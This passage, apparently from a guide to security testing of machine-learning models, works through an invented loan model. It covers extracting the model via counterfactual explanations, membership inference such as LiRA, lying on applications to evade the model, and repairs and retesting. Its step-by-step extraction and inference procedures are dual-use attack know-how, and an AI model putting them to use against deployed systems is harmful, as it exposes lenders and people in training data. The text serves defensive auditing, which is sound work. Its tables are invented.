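The invented loan model's boosted trees have no useful gradients, but a counterfactual explanation reveals a point at or near the boundary between approval and refusal. With a linear model, one such explanation can be enough to reveal the ratio of the weights. For example, an explanation for the applicant whom the old logistic regression scored at 0.234 might change only debt, income and loan size, which have weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3 per standard deviation. The nearest approved application has 0.163 standard deviations less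 debt, 0.102 more income and a loan 0.061 smaller. These changes are in the ratio 8 : 5 : 3, like the weights, because the shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it.

That works when the tool measures straight-line distance. According to Vidal and Ferry, if the tool instead measures distance as the sum of the changes or as the largest single change, an attacker needs one more counterfactual than there are features, or 21 for this lender. A tool that uses the sum tends to change only the most effective feature, so each counterfactual reveals less.

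A lender could return robust counterfactuals, which remain valid if the applicant slightly misses the target. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) finds that this doubles the number of queries needed to extract a linear model when the attacker knows the allowed margin. Going from 21 queries to 42 would cost the broker another $10.50.

The exact attack on tree models in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* works like this:

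1. Submit the centre of the range of possible inputs and ask for the nearest counterfactual.
2. Each field that differs in the answer reveals a threshold. If the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), the model has a threshold at 0.4 on the second field.
3. Split the range there and repeat the query inside each part.
4. When a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision.

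With *s*ᵢ thresholds on field *i*, the worst case takes

2(*s*₁ + 1)(*s*₂ + 1) … (*s*ₘ + 1) − 1 queries.

For two fields with three thresholds each, that is 31 queries. For 20 such fields it is about 2.2 trillion, so the guarantee alone is no reason for the lender to worry. Real models can be much easier to extract. On single trees, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' path-finding method. On random forests trained on criminal records with five features, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes. The experiments didn't include boosted trees.

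The attack also requires an interface that returns the truly nearest counterfactual inside any region the attacker chooses, for example with income between 30,000 and 40,000. A refusal letter doesn't do this, but an interactive "what would get me approved?" page with adjustable limits might.

An attacker without such a page can train a surrogate on both the decisions and the counterfactuals. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, did this with small neural networks and compared the results with surrogates trained on decisions alone. The table shows fidelity when the attacker didn't know the network's design:

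| Data | Decisions only | 100 explained queries | 1,000 explained queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 81.3% (8,059 queries) | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Criminal reoffending | 85.0% (1,192 queries) | 88.1% | 92.4% |
| Credit-card defaults | 88.5% (4,948 queries) | 97.1% | 98.4% |

The first column probably makes explanations look more powerful than they are. The decision-only surrogates classified 76.1% of the census records and 77.9% of the credit-card records correctly, the same as a model that always gives the more common answer, so they had apparently learned almost nothing. The experiment shows that queries answered with explanations produce good copies, but it doesn't show how many plain queries each one replaces.

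Counterfactuals have an advantage here because each comes with the opposite decision from the original query, which balances the surrogate's training data. Knowledge of the population also mattered. When Aïvodji and colleagues sent random values instead of realistic census records, the surrogate reached only 84 to 86% after 1,000 explained queries.

### Which explanations reveal membership

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether gradient explanations reveal which records were in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from training records, so small changes to those records affect the prediction less. The attack therefore flags a record as a member when the numbers in its explanation vary little.

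The attack worked on shopping histories with 600 features and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170 features, where the networks had heavily overfitted. It did no better than guessing on census incomes or on diabetic patients' records, which had two classes and far fewer features, and it was ineffective on photographs. In artificial data with up to about 100 features, the size of the gradient was almost unrelated to membership, and the loan model has 20 features.

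Even where the attack worked, Shokri and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped an attacker who could already compute the model's loss. Explanations are more dangerous when the interface hides the model's scores. For example, Shapley values add up to the score minus the average score, so a lender that lists all of them in a refusal letter reveals the score it withheld.

Attacks on SmoothGrad and LIME, which both rely on altered copies of the record, did no better than guessing. The LIME result comes from networks trained on only 1,000 records. On the shopping data, the gradient attack also failed at that size, so the result there is weak evidence that LIME leaks less than gradients do. The hospital data provides better evidence, because the gradient attack succeeded there and the LIME attack failed.

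*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, also finds that methods of this kind are comparatively resilient, but warns that the artificial copies can make the explanations less faithful to the model. It reports other work in which Shapley values improved membership attacks on interfaces that return only labels. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) reports further leaks through attributions and looks for attacks that identify individuals at a low false-positive rate. Shokri and colleagues measured average accuracy, which could be near 50% even when such leaks exist.

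### Explanations that return training records

Some tools explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. They can measure a record's influence by retraining the model without it and seeing how much the loss on the case being explained changes. A training record often has a large influence on its own prediction, so an attacker can submit a person's record and see whether the tool returns it. If it does, the attacker knows that the record was in the training data, with no risk of a false positive.

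Shokri and colleagues submitted every training record to logistic regressions trained on about 2,000 records and counted how many came back:

| Data | One example shown | Five shown | Ten shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Census incomes | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Pictures of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |

People in small groups were often more exposed. With five examples shown, the tool returned every patient under 10, a group of only about four in each training set. In the census data, it returned 40% of Asian and Pacific Islander people, compared with 21% overall, but only 1% of people under 20. Hardly any of those young people earned over $50,000, so the model could predict their incomes from age without relying on individual records.

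An attacker can recover training records without having any to start with. The researchers recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training pictures, each represented by 2,048 numbers, by choosing queries on which the already recovered records had little influence. The same method recovered under 5% of the patient and census records, though submitting the recovered records as new queries exposed more.

A lender that explains a refusal by describing "a similar past applicant" reveals one customer's finances to another, even without an attack. Some counterfactual explanation tools also use real records as their examples. The tester should compare every returned example with the training table and count exact and near matches.

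### Rerunning the tests with explanations switched on

The tester needs a result without explanations and a result with them, using the same inputs and the same number of queries.

1. Change the attack so that it uses the explanation. Add each counterfactual to the surrogate's training data, or train the surrogate to match the attributions as well as the scores.
2. Give the plain attack its best settings, and check that it beats a model that gives everyone the same answer.
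3. Count one explained query as one query, but also show how many plain queries would do as well.
4. For membership, have the shadow models produce explanations in the same way as the target, and give them to the attack alongside the score.
5. Repeat the evasion test, letting the applicant follow the explanation she received.

The invented lender tries five formats for the explanation its partner API sends with each refusal. The last column shows the share of declined applicants who gain approval with one false application, within the test plan's limits on income and the two lengths of time.

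| Explanation | Surrogate's agreement after 1,000 quotes | Gain approval by lying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 4.7% |
| Two reasons from a fixed list | 92% | 4.9% |
| All 20 Shapley values | 94% | 5.5% |
| Nearest counterfactual in income, job and address | 95% | 8.4% |
| The same, with income rounded up to the next 5,000 | 95% | 7.1% |
| Nearest counterfactual in debt and loan size | 94% | 4.7% |

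LiRA finds 1.5% of members with every explanation format, because the partner API already returns the score. However, giving the broker the nearest counterfactual reduces the number of quotes he needs to copy the model with 95% agreement to 1,000, from between 3,000 and 10,000 without explanations.

Explanations affect evasion the most. An applicant who learns exactly what income would have been enough can enter it next time, reaching the same 8.4% as the exhaustive search without having to search. Rounding the disclosed income to a multiple of 5,000 helps little because the model's most exploitable threshold, 40,000, is already one.

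### What each protection costs the applicant

Giving an applicant two reasons from a fixed list leaks very little, but it also tells her little. She learns that her income counted against her but not whether she needs another 1,000 or 20,000, so she may spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

Coarser counterfactuals tell a loan applicant more, but less accurately. If she needs 41,000 and the lender tells her 45,000, she may wait longer than necessary. If the lender rounds down, she may follow the advice and be refused again. Coarser counterfactuals also don't reliably protect the model. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, surrogates trained on approximate counterfactuals were more faithful than those trained on exact ones, apparently because the approximate ones were more varied.

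A limit on explanations per person hardly affects honest applicants, who need only one or two. Aïvodji and colleagues warn that an attacker can divide queries among many ordinary-looking accounts. The lender can make this harder by leaving explanations out of the partner API and sending them only to applicants whose identity it has checked.

Explanations with a differential privacy guarantee contain deliberate noise, so two identical applicants can receive different reasons, and one may act on a reason that hardly affected the decision about her. The guarantee would protect the people in the training data but not the model. Explanations didn't make membership inference more successful in this lender's test, so the noise would make its applicants' reasons less reliable for no measured benefit.

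The last format in the table suits this lender best, together with the two reasons and the limit per person. A letter could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had owed 6,000 less or asked for 2,000 less. She can act on either, and she can't fake the lower debt because the lender reads it from her credit file.

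## Repairing, retesting and deciding on release

The invented loan model missed all three pass marks, so under the test plan the lender must repair it and repeat the tests before release. The lender can change how it trains the model, what the interface returns, or what its staff check before they pay out a loan.

### Reducing what the model memorises

The simplest repair for a membership leak is to make the model fit its training records less closely. Developers can stop training earlier, since Chen and colleagues found that membership attacks improved steadily during training. They can also start from a network already trained on other data. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on the CIFAR-100 photographs, the best attack reached a balanced accuracy of 73%, compared with 82% against a network trained from scratch.

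The invented lender raises the penalty on its trees' leaf values from λ = 1 to λ = 10 and requires at least 100 borrowers in every leaf. The share of members that LiRA identifies at a 0.1% false-positive rate falls from 1.5% to 0.3%. To measure the cost, the tester ranks the 20,000 held-back borrowers by predicted risk and counts the defaults among the 18,000 safest, finding 500 with the first model and 506 with the repaired one. At an average loss of $3,000, the six extra defaults cost the lender about $18,000 for every 18,000 loans. The lender must choose the penalty using only the training half, because otherwise the held-back half would no longer give a fair comparison.

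Deleting the most exposed records works badly as a repair. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested it on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. LiRA at first identified 1.5% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. They then removed the 5,000 photographs that were easiest to attack and trained again, which lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. After retraining, LiRA identified 0.6% of the remaining members, whereas it would have identified 0.1% if their exposure had stayed the same.

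Removing 5,000 random photographs, or the 5,000 safest, made almost no difference to the attack, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the result. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a record is unusual only in comparison with the others, so removing the most unusual records makes the next most unusual ones stand out. If the invented lender deleted the 150 borrowers whom LiRA flagged, it should expect some others to become exposed. The same could happen when customers ask the lender to delete their data, especially if the most exposed customers have learned of their risk from an audit.

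Differential privacy, the mathematical limit on one record's influence, is the only one of these repairs that comes with a guarantee. The usual training method for neural networks is DP-SGD. At each step it computes a gradient *g*ᵢ for every record in a batch of *B*, shortens any gradient longer than a limit *C*, and adds random noise:

step direction = (1/*B*) [ Σ *g*ᵢ · min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise with standard deviation σ*C* ].

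The limit stops an unusual record from having a large effect on the parameters, and the noise masks the effect that remains. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) lists lower accuracy and heavy computation as the usual drawbacks.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) write in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that, on CIFAR-10, current techniques can't combine high accuracy with even a moderate privacy guarantee of ε = 8 unless some of the data is public. They reached 88% accuracy only with ε above 3,000 and 91% only with ε above 100 million, values too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. In practice, the small amount of noise still protected unusual records much better than the five informal defences they tested, but at about 92% accuracy most of that protection was gone.

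DP-SGD doesn't suit boosted trees, but developers can add noise to the sums used to calculate each leaf's value. Suppose the invented lender does this with ε = 1. LiRA then does no better than guessing, but defaults among the 18,000 safest borrowers rise to 590. That is 84 more than with the stronger penalty and costs the lender another $252,000, which is hard to justify unless it has promised its customers a privacy guarantee.

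### Making a copy cost more

The tester repeats the extraction test on the model with the stronger penalty, using three formats for the partner API's answer. The invented results show how often the best surrogate agrees with the model:

| Partner API returns | After 1,000 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probability to four decimals | 93% | 97% |
| Probability to two decimals | 93% | 96% |
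| Decision only | 90% | 94% |

Rounding hardly helps, because a surrogate trained on thousands of answers averages out the rounding errors. Returning only the decision brings the result below the 95% mark, but then honest brokers can't tell a client how close she came.

A query limit works only if an attacker can't get around it by waiting. The hypothetical lender allows 1,000 quotes a month, so a broker could collect 10,000 in ten months. If the busiest honest partner asked for 640 quotes last year, the lender could lower the limit to 1,000 a year per company without restricting honest partners at that level of use. It would have to verify each company's identity to stop one broker from opening ten accounts. Even then, ten brokers could collect 10,000 quotes in a year by sharing their answers.

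Hall's 2019 article for O'Reilly also proposes a second login step, artificially slow answers and a count of how many similar queries the model has recently received. None of these proposals has measured benefits. The count is useful for flagging suspicious applications for human review. Hall also suggests that a later model could learn to score such applications badly. That seems unwise for loans, because employees of the same firm can have nearly the same income and job history, and the lender would be refusing them for resembling one another.

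He also proposes an alert when a query closely matches a record used in development, because someone running a membership attack has to submit such records. The lender must keep the alert invisible to the person submitting the query, since blocking or delaying matching queries would reveal who was in the training data. Returning customers will also match their own old records, so staff should look for accounts whose queries match many different people's records.

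### Making altered inputs fail

For image classifiers, the main repair is adversarial training, which replaces the ordinary training goal with

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

The developer attacks each training picture within the budget *S*, then adjusts the parameters θ to classify the attacked picture correctly. With a ten-step attack, each update needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. This training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the RobustBench results for CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network was about eight percentage points less accurate on them than the undefended one.

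Developers can avoid most of the computation in adversarial training by using single-step attacks, but the training may then fail without warning. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) studies this failure, called catastrophic overfitting. The network learns a shortcut that defeats the single-step attack, and it becomes vulnerable to multi-step attacks. In one of Lin's runs, this happened in the ninth epoch. A tester who used only the same single-step attack would see excellent results and miss the failure.

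For the loan model, the lender can check the facts instead. It first adds monotonic constraints, so that more income or more years in a job or at an address can never raise the predicted risk. On their own, these reduce the share of refused applicants who can lie their way to approval from 7.7% to 6.1%, which still fails the 5% mark. But they make an inexpensive check possible:

1. Score the application as submitted. If the model refuses it, stop.
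2. Divide the stated income by 1.1, subtract two years from each of the two lengths of time, and score it again.
3. If the second version would be refused, ask for payslips and proof of the dates before paying out.

Suppose an applicant who would be refused on her true details exaggerates within the test's budget. Her true income and dates are at least as good as those in the second version, so the constraints guarantee that the second version scores no better than her true details would. The model rejects that version too, and staff ask for her documents. Without the constraints, the lender would have to score every combination of income and dates in between.

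In the invented data, the check requires documents from 110 of 4,000 honest approved applicants. At $12 each, that is $1,320 for every 5,000 applications, plus a short delay for those 110 people. The check doesn't catch forged payslips or larger lies. When applicants can overstate their income by 20%, 4% of those who would otherwise be refused are still approved without a request for documents.

### When one repair weakens another defence

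The stronger penalty on the loan model's leaves made its scores smoother and slightly easier to copy. The surrogate's agreement after 10,000 queries rose from 96% to 97%. The document check also leaks information, because an applicant asked for payslips learns that she is close to the approval limit. A broker could use this to map the limit. The lender should therefore word every approval as "approved, subject to checks", ask for documents only after the offer, and also request them from 90 approved applicants chosen at random. The random requests would also show how much applicants exaggerate.

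Privacy repairs can also make an image classifier easier to fool. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied model inversion rather than membership inference. In model inversion, an attacker who has a network's parameters reconstructs the faces it was trained on. A separate network recognised the right person in 88% of the reconstructions from an undefended face-recognition network, and in 19% of those from a network with one of the best defences. But the defended network's accuracy fell from 91% to zero when an attacker could change each colour value by 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

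Across 18 networks, each point of protection against reconstruction was associated with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of accuracy under attack, depending on the size of the change. Torp and colleagues attribute this to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right label but are invisible to people and can be destroyed by small changes. A network that relies on them stores less of the information that makes a face recognisable. To test the idea, they trained ten networks and rewarded half of them for using such patterns. The reconstruction rate was 84% without the reward and 6.5% with it.

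The experiment is good evidence for a trade-off, but it is less clear how much the trade-off matters in practice. An ordinary image file stores colour in steps of about 0.004, so it can't store a change of 0.0005. Attacks with the usual budget of 8/255 completely defeated every network in the comparison, including the undefended one. The defence therefore removed a kind of robustness that most attackers wouldn't have noticed. Torp and colleagues also cite work on the opposite problem, in which adversarial training made membership inference and extraction easier. An owner who repairs an image classifier against adversarial examples should repeat the privacy tests, even if the first ones were clean.

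Combining several defences makes the outcome harder to predict. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 published defences, found that about 30% had no public code from their developers, and got 11 working together in one system. Sharma and colleagues ran more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10. How one defence affected another depended on the stage of training at which they applied it, and sometimes on the order of two defences within a stage. They compared each combination with the same combination minus one defence, and treated differences under 2% as noise. The lender can make the same kind of comparison by adding one repair at a time and running all three tests after each.

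### Attacking the repaired model afresh

A repair often stops the attack that revealed the problem but not a slightly different one. One of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues examined replaces the model's confidences with random ones in the same order. Against this defence, LiRA identified only 2.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Aerni and colleagues then ignored the confidences and checked whether the model correctly classified 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each picture. This attack found nearly three times as many members.

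The differentially private network of Chen and colleagues shows the same danger. LiRA identified 2.5% of members when they trained the network normally and none when they trained it with DP-SGD. But an attack with a separate threshold for each class still identified 3.0% after DP-SGD, down from 8.9%, so a tester who repeated only LiRA would have reported that the leak was gone.

The retest also has to measure the risk to the people most exposed to the attack. Aerni and colleagues imagine a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person is in the data and protects everybody else perfectly. In a dataset of 50,000 records, this adds at most 0.002 percentage points to the attack's overall true-positive rate, so the model would pass nearly any test based on an average.

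Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 networks to find the CIFAR-10 photograph that LiRA identified 99.9% of the time, compared with the 4% average. They also found a substitute for this search that needs only 64 networks. They planted 500 records designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones, put each into the training data of a random half of the networks, and measured the attack on those records alone. Pictures with deliberately wrong labels worked well as planted records for most defences. One of the five defences trains its final network only on artificial pictures and looked the most private on average, but the attack identified 72% of the wrongly labelled pictures in its original training data.

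The planted records have to suit the defence being tested. Another defence never uses a record to train the model that supplies the answer for that record. Against this defence, the LiRA attack found only 14% of wrongly labelled pictures, but it found 53% when each picture had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the data, because the wrong label leaked through the duplicate.

For the invented loan model, the tester takes 200 low-risk borrowers who repaid and marks them as defaulters, so that they resemble the unusual defaulter with 20 years in the same job. They shouldn't resemble one another, or the model could learn them as a group. He trains 64 models with the original settings and 64 with the repaired ones, which takes about two hours, and deletes the models afterwards. LiRA identifies 61% of the planted borrowers with the original settings and 9% with the repaired ones, again at a 0.1% false-positive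 rate. The ordinary test result of 0.3% is well within the pass mark, but someone with a very unusual history is still about 30 times as exposed as that average suggests.

The extraction and evasion tests need new attacks too. An attacker can guess that a loan model has monotonic constraints, so the tester adds them to the surrogate. The tester also searches for new thresholds instead of only retrying the old one at an income of 40,000.

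### What no successes in 300 attempts are worth

Finally, the tester sends altered applications through the whole system, including the document check. He takes 300 new refusals, about three days' worth, that nobody used in designing the repair. For each one, he raises income by 10% and both lengths of time by two years. Because of the constraints, no other change within the budget would be more likely to turn a refusal into an approval. Before the repair, the same test on the first model flipped 12 of 300 refusals, or 4%. After the repair, none of the 300 is approved without a request for documents.

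A count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent attempts would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

A success rate above about 1% would therefore have produced at least one success in 95% of such tests. This is the same 3/*n* rule as for false alarms, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts.

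The limit of 1% applies only to this attack, on applicants like these. It doesn't cover income overstated by 20%, forged payslips or next year's applicants. If 100 of the refusals came from one broker with similar clients, the attempts weren't independent and the limit should be higher. The lender can't keep adjusting the repair until the same 300 attempts all fail, because the repair would then fit those attempts rather than fix the underlying weakness.

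In this example, the tester can prove from the constraints that the check catches every lie within the budget, which is a stronger argument than the count. The 300 attempts test whether the programmers built the check correctly.

### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Suppliers must, where appropriate, address threats including adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, but the article sets no pass marks. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

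Data-protection law already applies. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in its training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. An assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board lists resistance to membership inference among the evidence a regulator may examine.

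The repaired loan model would be hard to defend as anonymous, because LiRA still identifies 9% of the planted borrowers. The lender should treat the model file as personal data, restrict access to it and plan how to handle deletion requests.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, is working on a common way to run such tests. In June 2025 it announced PANAME, a project with the French cybersecurity agency and two public research partners to build a software library for auditing the privacy of AI models. The project is planned to last 18 months, until about the end of 2026. Until regulators agree on a standard test, a model's owner has to justify its own choice of attacks.

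NIST's guidance in the United States is voluntary. It includes the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues and Special Publication 800-226, on evaluating claims of differential privacy, both published in March 2025. Special Publication 800-226 advises buyers to ask what the guarantee protects. If the guarantee covers single records, a borrower with three loans in the table gets weaker protection than a borrower with one.

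### The decision on the loan model

| Version | Members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Surrogate's agreement after 10,000 queries | Refused applicants who gain approval by lying | Defaults among the 18,000 safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | At most 0.5% | Below 95% | At most 5% | – |
| Old logistic regression | 0.2% | Over 99% after 21 queries | 4.8% | 545 |
| Loan model as first tested | 1.5% | 96% | 8.4% | 500 |
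| With stronger penalty and larger leaves | 0.3% | 97% | 7.7% | 506 |
| The same, with monotonic constraints | 0.3% | 97% | 6.1% | 509 |
| Differentially private trees, ε = 1 | 0.1% | 96% | 9.0% | 590 |
| Constrained model with decisions only and document checks | 0.3% | 94% | None without documents | 509 |

All the figures are invented. The lender should not release the first model. Retraining alone isn't enough, because no version passes all three tests until the lender also changes the interface and checks documents. The lender should use the version in the last row for the web form. Partners get only decisions, and each verified company gets up to 1,000 queries a year.

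Compared with the first model, this leads to nine more defaults for every 18,000 loans, at a cost of $27,000. It also requires document checks and annoys some brokers. Keeping the old logistic regression would lead to 45 more defaults than the first model, and anyone could copy it for about ten dollars.

The extraction mark is the least important of the three. A surrogate trained on public data already agreed with the first model on 87% of decisions, so the brokers lose a useful number to protect a fairly small advantage. The lender could reasonably have set a looser mark before the test, but loosening it after seeing the results would make the other marks negotiable too.

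The plan set no pass mark for the planted borrower records, so the 9% result for them can't count as a failure. It is still a reason for the lender to restrict the model file to staff who need it, because a broker who sees only decisions can't run that attack. The lender should also agree on a pass mark for planted records before the next test.

### What to log, and when to test again

For each query, the lender should record the time, the verified account, the values submitted, the answer, any explanation sent and the version of the model. It should also record which applicants had to send documents and what those documents showed. Staff can use this log to see whether one company is submitting small variations of the same application, or records of many past borrowers. The log contains sensitive financial information, so the lender should limit who can read it and set a date for deleting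 it.

Some events should trigger a new test without waiting for an alert:

| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The lender retrains the model or removes people from the training data | All three, with new planted records |
| The interface returns a new field or a new kind of explanation | All three |
| A partner gets a higher query limit | Extraction, at the new limit |
| The random document requests show many incomes overstated by more than 10% | Evasion, with a larger budget |
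| Researchers publish a stronger attack on tree models | The exposure it concerns |
| A year passes without any of these | All three |

Carlini and colleagues found that removing a few people from the training data can expose others who appeared safe in the last audit, which is a reason to repeat the membership test after even a small deletion.

The lender also needs a model to use if a new test fails. Hall suggests falling back on a simpler, trusted model, which here would be the old logistic regression. It would lead to about 36 more defaults per 18,000 loans than the repaired model, and the lender would have to keep it off the partner API.
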